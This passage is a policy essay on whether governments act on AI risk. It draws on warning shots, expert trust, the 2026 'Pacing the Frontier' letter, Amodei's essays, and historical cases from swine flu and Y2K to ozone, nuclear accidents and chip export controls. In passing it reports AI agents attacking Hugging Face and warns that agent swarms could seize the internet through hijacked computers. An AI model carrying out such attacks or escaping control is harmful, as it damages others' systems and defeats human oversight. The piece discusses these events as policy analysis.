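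The responses available to a government may depend on the kind of event that occurs. A pandemic puts health ministries in charge and a cyberattack puts security agencies in charge, and these bodies have their own experts and half-finished plans. Within three weeks of the attack on Colonial Pipeline, the US government issued new cybersecurity rules for pipelines. If an AI system had helped the attackers, those rules would still have been the easiest to issue.

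The eight conditions make success look very unlikely if they are all necessary. An event with an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each one would have only a 17 per cent chance of meeting all eight. But the conditions are related, since a terrible event is more likely to be both visceral and surprising, and some may not be necessary. *Warning shots* gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, which shook American confidence and changed the country's institutions without hurting anyone. The paper also allows that society might recognise the danger without a sudden event, and that several smaller steps might achieve what no single shock does.

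Their condition about backlash also reflects what they want. Someone who wants a halt needs people to turn against AI development, while someone who wants mandatory security tests for powerful models might be satisfied with the response to a large cyberattack. Even the direction of the response is uncertain. One participant in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* thought it entirely plausible that a warning shot would delay powerful AI, and equally plausible that it would speed up its arrival.

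### When the risk grows but nothing happens

A large AI disaster may come without smaller ones before it. Leicht suggests that safeguards could prevent most small harms while leaving large ones possible. Amateurs would give up trying to misuse a model, and the first person to get past the safeguards would have the skill and money to do something terrible.

Near-misses do little to make the danger visible. A company might discover in testing that a model is unreliable, or a supplier might become suspicious just before shipping a pathogen to an AI agent. Leicht thinks such cases make good examples for a slide presentation but rarely become national news. This matters if AI catastrophes become more likely over time without smaller disasters becoming common. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent in the first year and doubles every year, reaching 16 per cent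 in the fifth. There is still a 72 per cent chance that the five years pass without one, so the public might not notice that the annual risk had grown sixteenfold.

*If Anyone Builds It* makes the related argument that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Systems may cause little damage until they are capable enough to cause a great deal.

### Gradual job loss

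Leicht thinks that even job loss, which people would certainly feel, may produce no wake-up call until far too late. He expects consulting and software firms to hire fewer people in each cohort, new companies to start with smaller staffs, and online gig work to shrink gradually. Villages would not empty as some did in the nineteenth century, and the change from month to month would be too small to make headlines.

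Suppose 2.5 per cent of an occupation's workers leave each year and employers normally replace them all, but then hiring starts to fall by 2 per cent a month. After three years, hiring has fallen by about half, but total employment is only about 2 per cent lower because nearly everyone who had a job still has it. A labour ministry that watched total employment would barely notice the change, even though graduates would find half as many openings. The people harmed are those who were never hired, so they have no former employer to blame and no colleagues to protest with.

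A recession might make job losses from AI sudden, since companies often cut staff when sales fall. But the recession would also be another explanation for the losses, and economists could argue for years about how many were due to AI.

Some philosophers are more hopeful, and think rapid automation could mobilise labour movements around the world behind an international ban on frontier AI research. This doesn't directly contradict Leicht, who describes gradual losses. Workers who lose their jobs in the same month know whom to organise with, and parties have a reason to seek their votes. If the losses are spread over a decade, parties may notice only after many people have lost their jobs, when it is too late for a policy to prevent those losses.

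Even if job loss alarmed people, Leicht expects ministers to consult unions and employers rather than people who worry about losing control of AI. He also thinks the first big shock matters most, because the positions politicians take and the laws they pass in response to one AI problem will make it harder for a later disaster to change policy. He therefore advises people who work on advanced AI to form alliances with unions and other groups now, since nobody can predict which problem will make headlines first. His claim about the first shock is plausible but speculative. British governments reacted better to the Delta variant than to the first wave of Covid-19, so a first response doesn't always determine later ones.

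### Attention without a disaster

One writer who has followed the debate about AI risk for more than 15 years argued in 2026 that governments don't need a disaster to act. The writer has seen more and more people become concerned over that time, and very quickly since the start of 2026. In the writer's view, most people already care about staying alive but either aren't paying attention or don't understand the situation, and public statements by experts or a fairly harmless incident can change that. People also regularly get upset about things that matter much less.

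The writer mainly argues that AI differs from the dangers people usually compare it with. Politicians could often safely wait for an oil spill or a terrorist attack before acting, because it was unlikely to kill them personally. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, perhaps without a smaller disaster first. If politicians realised this, they would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. Governments did this with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential they recognised before anyone had detonated one.

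One reader replied that people do need something visceral, because most beliefs are emotional, but that it need not be real. Detailed scenarios, films and even video games might work. There is some precedent. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, had left him greatly depressed. Four years later, in 1987, he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles, though a new Soviet leader probably mattered much more.

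The nuclear comparison shows that a government can take an unprecedented danger seriously before it has harmed anyone. But the American government responded by building the bomb, partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed nuclear disarmament only in 1946, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they could not agree on how to do it. Roosevelt also could not check the physics himself. He acted in 1939 because he believed the claim, in a letter signed by Albert Einstein, that such a bomb might be possible.

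## Trust in expert warnings

Like Roosevelt, a government that acts on AI before the harm is visible will have to act on a claim it can't check. Trust in experts matters most at that stage, because once thousands of people are ill, a minister can count the cases.

A minister may doubt that the experts know enough to predict the danger, suspect that they benefit from predicting it, or notice that equally qualified people disagree. A good forecasting record helps with the first doubt, but it won't reassure a minister who thinks the forecaster wants to hold back a competitor. Agreement matters even when nobody questions the experts' honesty. In early 2020, for example, Britain's advisers took almost three weeks to reach a consensus on how deadly the new virus was.

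### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Experts may also keep quiet about a danger that many of them privately see. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that was filling with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time. If students had been as likely to react in company, someone in a group of three would have reacted 98 per cent of the time, but someone did in only three of the eight groups. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time. The students didn't want to look panicky, so they tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting.

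Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses this experiment to explain what a fire alarm is for. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. People leave anyway because everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else hears it. This common knowledge means that nobody looks foolish for leaving.

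He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will have no such alarm. Even the people who build a technology often can't tell when it is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know even less, so they think the technology is further away than it is.

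People can also explain away each milestone. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier to automate than many had thought. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. He concluded that their confidence about the coming decades was not based on a detailed model of progress.

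If he is right, anyone who waits for a clear sign will always feel that it is too early to act. To check where this feeling comes from, he suggests asking whether you would find a policy much easier to support if everyone on Earth gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed that the policy was the right response. If so, your hesitation has more to do with other people's opinions than with the date.

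One reader of the essay replied that people obey fire alarms largely because schools drill them to. Perhaps governments could choose a somewhat arbitrary milestone and practise responding to it. That would help with the common knowledge problem, provided they still agreed on the response when AI reached the milestone.

### The statements of 2023 and 2026

Public warnings in recent years have made it much less embarrassing to worry about AI. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined scientists in signing a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so a minister who raised the subject after that could point to respected people who shared the concern.

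On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later. They included Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and, according to Fortune (2026), the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

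The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI down and took no position on whether to use it yet. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is one reason so many people could sign. He also thinks the letter is deliberately vague about the dangers, so that people could sign without agreeing on them. Nate Soares complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean anything from a security problem to the end of humanity.

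Yudkowsky expected people to fear looking foolish for calling AGI imminent until it was very close. This now looks too pessimistic, unless AGI is very close. But he also predicted that no sign would make everyone agree it was time to act, and so far he has been right. In September, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued against an industry-wide slowdown. Experts now know that many of their colleagues are worried, but they disagree about what to do.

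Even at the AI companies, most employees did not sign the letter. Thezvi quotes a count by Andrew Trask on the day of publication, when 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn and are rough. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the fact that others didn't sign does not show that they opposed the letter. Like the students in the smoky room, some may have been waiting to see what their colleagues did.

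### How far experts disagree

Forecasts of AGI vary so much that a minister can find one to justify almost any policy. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. A randomly chosen group, asked about every *task* instead, gave 44 years. A reader of his essay pointed out that the first group had just estimated dates for a series of individual occupations, and may have chosen a late date for the full set to be consistent with those answers. When AI Impacts repeated the exercise with 2,778 researchers in 2023, the dates were 2116 for every occupation and 2047 for every task.

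Those researchers' median estimate was also a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of them put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Most had not studied the risk in depth, and the survey is three years old, which is a long time in AI.

More recent forecasts from people close to the technology tend to have shorter timelines. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI automates research projects that take people months. They think policymakers should require companies to report how much of their research they have automated, which would also help settle disagreements about timelines.

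Soares describes experts as split between those who put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and those who put it above 90. He says that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. By this reasoning, a government doesn't need a consensus to act if even the optimists' estimate is alarming.

Some experts think the danger is much smaller than others warn, or that drastic precautions would do more harm than good. In AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly to new tools, however quickly those tools improve. They want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They oppose drastic measures to prevent superintelligence because they think such measures could concentrate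 power and leave society more fragile. A review in Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

The two sides can still agree on some measures, since Narayanan and Kapoor also favour collecting better evidence about risks. Positions have also shifted somewhat. Dean Ball, the sceptic of regulation who called democratic government reactive, now works at OpenAI and signed "Pacing the Frontier". He says he doesn't know whether slowing AI down will ever be necessary, but that having no plan would be negligent.

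The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, while those who wait for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or find that it is too late to reduce the risk. Ninety-six experts contributed to the report, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies. The report describes two ways to soften the dilemma. One is to agree in advance on what will trigger action, as suggested earlier for a speed-up in AI research. The other is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, so that ministers have less to take on trust.

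### Warnings from the companies that build AI

When the head of an AI company calls his own industry's products dangerous, it sounds like a statement against interest, which courts sometimes give extra weight because people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they are true. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He was worried by how much faster AI had advanced since the summer and by incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he warned that a slightly more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could seize the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a lasting network of hijacked computers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed his essay within two days.

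Many people doubted Amodei's motives. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The newspaper answers with economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford to comply with Amodei's rules, and questions whether the outside evaluators he favours are independent of Anthropic. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that Vice President JD Vance thought the companies' pleas looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* suspects instead that Amodei wants to pre-empt stricter government regulation. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that others saw a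 marketing ploy before Anthropic sells shares to the public. Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

The employees' letter raises similar doubts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Readers therefore can't treat it as a message that staff sent independently of their employers.

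How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no danger. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is about to become very dangerous, and that the companies would warn of this 90 per cent of the time if it were true. If they would also warn 10 per cent of the time when it was false, a warning should raise the minister's estimate to 50 per cent. If they have so much to gain that they would warn half the time when it was false, the estimate should rise only to about 17 per cent. Even a self-serving warning is some evidence, unless the companies would give it just as often when there was no danger.

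A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up by making it. In September, TechRadar noted that none of the companies supporting Amodei had named a model that it would delay. This criticism is fair but weaker than it looks, because a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. The employees who signed the letter made this point.

Anthropic has since made some sacrifices. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and began testing a rule to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic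 has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though he still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

Anthropic's six-week delay to training is better evidence that it believes its own warning than another essay would be. But the delay is short, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the training would otherwise have started on time. The announcement also came a few weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), so a sceptic could see it as an attempt to influence the laws they might pass.

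A minister can assess Amodei's warning without deciding whether he is sincere, because the claim that AI agents attacked another company embarrasses the industry and METR has investigated it. Amodei also proposes that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. A minister could believe everything he says about the danger and still ask economists whether this rule would shut out smaller competitors.

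### Whom the public trusts

Americans trust scientists' ability more than their character. In a Pew Research Center survey published in November 2024, 89 per cent called research scientists intelligent, but 65 per cent called them honest. About 76 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public's interest, down from 87 per cent early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In the 2024 survey, the share was 88 per cent among Democrats and 66 per cent among Republicans, so Republicans may give less weight than Democrats to a warning from scientists.

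Trust in the people who control AI is much lower. In another Pew report, from April 2025, 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Among AI experts, surveyed separately, the figures were 55 and 53 per cent. These surveys predate the incidents of 2026.

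This creates a problem for warnings about AI, because many of the scientists who know most about the newest models work for companies that the public distrusts. University researchers are more independent but see less of the evidence. Someone who resigns from a company may be the most persuasive witness, because they have seen the models and given up a salary. The Tribune reports that one Anthropic engineer who recently left sees a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could cause human extinction by the end of the decade. But people who leave soon lose access to new evidence, so their warnings go out of date.

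### The epidemic that never came

Governments that act on a warning also take a risk. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus that scientists thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it. In March the head of the Centers for Disease Control, David Sencer, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter and recommended vaccinating the whole country.

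The warning became more certain as it moved up the government. A few days later the health secretary told the White House budget director that there *would* be a major epidemic, projected to kill a million Americans. On 24 March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. When insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, Congress made the federal government liable for injuries.

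Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people got the vaccine within about ten weeks. The epidemic never came. Doctors found that the vaccine seemed to cause about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated. The government suspended the programme in December, and Sencer lost his job early the next year.

The outcome doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, because a small chance of another 1918 could justify great expense. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised the experts for being overconfident in theories based on little evidence, and the government for committing itself in March to more than it needed to. The government could have ordered the vaccine at once and waited for signs that the virus was spreading before injecting anyone. No such signs had appeared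 by the summer. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" similarly asked now for the tools to slow AI and left the decision to use them for later.

A false alarm like this damages trust in experts' competence, sometimes for decades. When a different swine flu became a pandemic in 2009, sceptics of the new vaccine brought up the 1976 false alarm. Only about a quarter of Americans took the vaccine, though the mildness of most cases probably mattered more. If a government closed data centres because of a predicted AI disaster and researchers later found that the model had been harmless, the next experts to ask for a shutdown would be questioned about the first one.

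### The repairs that worked

A correct warning can damage trust too. Many twentieth-century computers stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars finding and fixing this fault, known as Y2K. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. The US military had trouble processing data from some spy satellites for a few days, and a British laboratory miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Many people decided that the danger had been a hoax or an excuse for consultants to sell repairs.

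Successful preparation can remove the evidence that it was needed, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Suppose somebody thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Y2K was a serious danger, and that if it was, repairs had a 90 per cent chance of preventing obvious failures. After a quiet New Year, they should still believe there is about a 47 per cent chance that the danger was real. But if they forget the repairs and assume that a real danger would have caused obvious failures 90 per cent of the time, they will put that chance at only 9 per cent.

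Some countries, including Italy and Russia, spent far less on Y2K repairs and also had few problems, which supported the sceptics better than the quiet New Year alone did. These countries depended less on computers and could use fixes that software companies had already developed for other customers, but the comparison still suggests that the richest countries spent more than they needed to.

The best evidence that the Y2K bug was dangerous came from tests run before the repairs. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car factories forward to the last day of 1999, and the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. AI companies could provide similar evidence by publishing what a model did before they fixed it. Otherwise, each disaster they prevent will look like a false alarm to people who never saw the fault.

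## Remedies, costs and rivalry between states

The Y2K bug was easy to deal with once people believed in it. Programmers knew how to fix it, most organisations paid for their own repairs, and a country that fixed its computers largely protected itself, whatever its neighbours did. Few dangers are this easy to deal with. A government may see a danger and trust the experts who warn of it, but still do nothing because it has no remedy it is able or willing to use.

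How tractable a danger is depends on three questions:

1. Does anyone know a remedy?
2. Who bears its cost?
3. Does it work if rivals refuse to use it?

A remedy may get cheaper over time, or a treaty may penalize countries that refuse to join. Both happened in the effort to protect the ozone layer.

### How governments saved the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift into the stratosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed any such loss.

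The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. Progress then stalled as chemical companies lobbied against further rules and the danger seemed to shrink. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences projected that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate had fallen to between 2 and 4 per cent.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic base had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. In September 1987, 28 months later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

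Governments could move quickly because the United Nations Environment Programme had been running treaty talks since 1982. They had signed a first agreement, the Vienna Convention, two months before the news from Antarctica. The convention required no cuts, but it gave diplomats who already knew the subject and each other a place to negotiate. The programme's director, Mostafa Tolba, brokered many of the compromises.

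Industry also changed sides. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to buy them, and it supported an international limit. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of its sales, and it stood to profit from their replacements. The prospect of a treaty revived the search for substitutes, even though people often cite ozone as a case where a treaty followed because a remedy was also ready.

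The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing, and the United States pushed for a strong treaty to cut CFCs. It had a selfish reason to do so, because by the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates, preventing skin cancer among Americans would be worth far more than the cuts cost, even if no other country made any. The treaty also made staying out expensive, because members agreed to stop trading CFCs with nonmembers. In 1990 they added a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

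The Montreal Protocol was too weak at first. Its members tightened it in 1990 and in 1992, when rich countries agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996. The world has since cut its use of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent from its 1990 level, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around 2066. Governments reacted 13 years after the warning, still in time to prevent most of the harm.

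Governments also signed the Montreal Protocol before they had proof of what caused the ozone hole. The decisive measurements, from aircraft that flew into the hole in August and September 1987, became public only after the signing.

### Free-riding and the climate

Climate change differs from ozone depletion mainly in who gains from a cut. In a simple example, ten identical countries can each spend 10 to cut emissions, and each cut prevents damage worth 3 to every country. A country that acts alone spends 10 and gets back 3. If all ten act, each gets back 30, a net gain of 20. But a country that free-rides, doing nothing while the other nine act, gains 27. If the cut cost 1 instead of 10, each country would make it regardless of the others, and the United States was roughly in that position with CFCs.

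Replacing fossil fuels also costs far more than replacing CFCs. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, whereas fossil fuels powered nearly every industry when governments first discussed a climate treaty. No oil company could expect to lead the market for alternatives as DuPont could for CFC substitutes.

### The forecast of an inevitable response

In 2018 a group of forecasters predicted a late, strong reaction to climate change and said when it would come. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported network of investors, commissioned the project, called the Inevitable Policy Response, to estimate how climate policy would affect its members' portfolios. In September 2019 Chatterjee, then the PRI's director of climate change, wrote that the most likely outcome was a response by 2025 that would be "forceful, abrupt, and disorderly because of the delay".

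She reasoned that governments were doing far too little to keep their promises under the 2015 Paris Agreement, and that this could not last. Teenagers were marching on parliaments, voters and companies wanted action, officials were starting to see a threat to national security, and clean technology was getting cheaper. The longer governments waited, the more they would have to do at once. The date was based on the agreement's schedule, which asks countries to review their progress and then make stronger pledges every five years. According to IPE (2019), the forecasters expected new policies to speed up between 2023 and 2025, and a carbon price of $40 to $60 a tonne by 2030 in the countries that moved first.

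In the PRI scenario, the response would not be enough to meet the 1.5°C target. Global emissions would fall 60 per cent between 2020 and 2050, putting the world on a path towards 2°C of warming. In the scenario, this was partly due to the lack of coordinated policy before 2023–25.

At first the forecasters grew more confident. In 2021 they raised their expectations in 48 per cent of 124 forecasts and lowered them in 6 per cent. Fulton (2021), who led the project, wrote that many people had thought the original prediction wishful, but that none of the 200 experts in a new survey doubted that more forceful action was coming. He credited Joe Biden's election and China's pledge to reach net zero emissions by 2060.

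Some of these forecasts are specific enough to check. The table compares several, from Fulton and from the October update in PRI (2021), with what governments had done by 2026.

| Forecast in 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The US could announce a national carbon price by 2025 | It did not |
| More countries will consider taxing the carbon in imports | The EU's charge took full effect in January 2026 |
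| India has already ended investment in new coal power | India has since planned at least 80 gigawatts more by 2032 |
| The US will close all its coal power stations by 2030 | In 2025 the government ordered some that were about to close to stay open |
| China will stop building new coal power after 2025 | It started building about 95 gigawatts in 2024, the most in almost a decade |
| Carbon prices will cover over 75 per cent of CO₂ emissions by 2030 | They covered about 28 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 |

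Governments did act in these years, but some have since retreated. Congress passed the largest package of climate subsidies in American history in 2022, then cut many of them in July 2025. The EU voted in 2023 to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed softening the ban. Only 13 countries met the original deadline for the 2025 pledges, which were supposed to set off the acceleration. Most of the pledges came late and had limited ambition, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Carbon policy*.

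Inevitable Policy Response's *2026 Transition Forecast* (2026) concedes that 2025 "did not deliver the policy ratchet" the group had predicted, and blames the American election. Its forecasters now consider about 2°C of warming most likely, up from about 1.8°C. But they still consider their thesis correct so far, because they have counted more than 600 climate policy announcements and actions in the G20 countries over four years. That is a much weaker claim than their 2019 one. A count of announcements doesn't show how strong the policies were, and "a policy response of some kind" over a decade is neither forceful nor abrupt.

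More usefully, they explain the missing surge by saying that earlier subsidies helped make solar panels, batteries and electric cars so cheap that people buy them anyway, which reduced the pressure for new policy. Cheap solar power also weakens free-riding, because a country that builds it gets cheaper electricity whatever its neighbours do. ACCR, an Australian investor group, points out that renewables grow faster than any other major energy source in every scenario of the International Energy Agency's 2025 outlook, even with the United States supporting fossil fuels. The forecasts did worse where no cheap substitute appeared, and the project's founders say they were too optimistic about forests and diets.

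The PRI's 2019 forecast overestimated what people would do, whereas Schubert warned about underestimating it. It is only one forecast, and a forceful response may still come, but it shows a weakness in the argument that pressure on governments has to build until they act. Voters can elect a party that opposes action, and partial solutions can relieve the pressure while the danger continues. Anyone who expects governments to react strongly to AI because inaction is unsustainable is making the PRI's argument, and should have some reason to think it will work better this time.

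### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear accidents suggest what makes governments act together. The three best-known accidents led to very different results, even though the technology was similar and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, already existed in each case.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. About 140,000 people left the area, although very little radiation escaped. President Carter appointed a commission, and the US regulator overhauled operator training and emergency planning. The industry set up an institute whose inspectors compared plants, so badly run ones came under pressure from their peers. Officials abroad read the American reports and revised their own procedures. The IAEA began sending teams of experts to plants, but only when a government invited them. No treaty followed, because the harm stayed in Pennsylvania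 and the accident revealed faults the United States could correct by itself.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Five months later, on 26 September, governments adopted two conventions at the IAEA. One requires countries to warn others quickly of an accident whose radiation could cross a border, and the other sets out how they will help each other.

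The IAEA probably saved years of negotiation. The Soviet Union was already a member, both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts, and its staff could draft a treaty. Without it, governments would first have had to agree on who should host the talks. Even the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which its supporters deliberately rushed, took 14 months.

Governments agreed on the conventions quickly, partly because the terms required little. The conventions did not close any reactors or set any safety standards. Governments did not agree on a separate convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994, and it let countries judge how to apply its principles.

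On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan's regulator gave the accident the highest severity rating, the same as Chernobyl's, but the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 convention to require upgrades at existing plants. Several countries with large nuclear industries, including the United States, opposed this, and in 2015 governments settled for another non-binding declaration. Most of the radiation had blown out over the Pacific. The conventions adopted after Chernobyl already covered warnings and assistance, which left only expensive measures, such as plant upgrades, to agree on.

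Germany reacted more strongly to the Fukushima accident than any other country, though it was 9,000 kilometres away. Its government had extended the lives of its reactors a few months earlier. Within days of the accident it shut down the oldest ones, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. Germany could act alone because closing its reactors protected Germans from accidents at them, even if France kept its own running. A country can't protect itself from an AI system built abroad by shutting down its own systems.

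### Five conditions for an agreement

One comparison of these accidents with ozone and Covid-19 suggests that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions hold beforehand or soon after it: a trusted institution with technical expertise exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main powers' interests align, and a solution is available. The table applies these conditions roughly to the five cases.

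| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone | Fukushima | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Disputed |
| Cross-border harm | No | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Aligned politics | Little reason to negotiate | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | No | No |
| Available solution | National | Yes | In development | Yes, but costly | Partly |
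| Result | No treaty | Two conventions in five months | Binding cuts in 28 months | Non-binding plan | Weak treaty after more than three years |

Governments adopted the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, the treaty prompted by Covid-19, in May 2025. It has no means of enforcement, the United States is not part of it, and negotiators postponed the rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens.

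Five cases can't establish five conditions, because the conditions can be present or absent in 32 combinations and the cases cover at most five. The comparison also relies on famous, well-documented cases that people in AI policy already discuss, and it presents its conclusions as a rough guide, not a way to predict events. "Aligned politics" is especially hard to assess because the best evidence that governments' interests were aligned is often that they signed an agreement. A disaster is not always necessary, since governments agreed to keep weapons out of Antarctica in 1959 and nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967 before anything had gone wrong in either place.

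The list also omits how much an agreement requires of states, which seems to explain a good deal. Both Chernobyl conventions required little, while the Fukushima proposals required much more, though the technology and the institution were the same. An AI disaster could therefore quickly lead to a treaty that requires countries to report accidents but doesn't limit what they build.

AI does poorly on most of the five conditions. It has no equivalent of the IAEA, with inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing trust. A cause may take months to establish, as with the pandemics and cyberattacks discussed earlier. Harm would probably cross borders, since software does so easily. The other two conditions are the interests of the great powers and the remedy itself.

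### Chips as a lever

Nobody yet knows how to build an AI system far more capable than people and be sure that it will do what we want. But governments have one blunt remedy, which is to slow development. The most advanced systems need huge numbers of specialised chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. Large data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide. A few governments could in principle find out who has the chips and keep new ones from anyone who breaks the rules. They have no comparable control over software, because anyone can copy it.

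The United States already limits chip sales to hold back China. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, may sell nothing more advanced there than the H200, its second-best product, and needs a licence to do so. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The inclusion of rented computing power also shows a gap in any scheme of this kind, because developers can use chips in another country without owning them.

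These controls could make a safety agreement harder to reach, because they are meant to keep America ahead, while an agreement to slow AI down would have to restrict American companies too. China is also responding by building its own chip industry. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s for this reason. He thinks China is probably many years behind, though he has an interest in saying that the policy works. If China succeeds, the supply of chips will no longer depend on a few companies in countries friendly to the United States, and a treaty based on counting chips will need Chinese inspectors as well as American ones.

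Better software also makes a limit on chips less effective. If improvements cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third every year, then after three years a developer allowed a fixed amount could build a system that would have needed 27 times as much at the start. The limit delays more capable systems, and governments would have to keep lowering it to extend the delay.

### The cost of restraint

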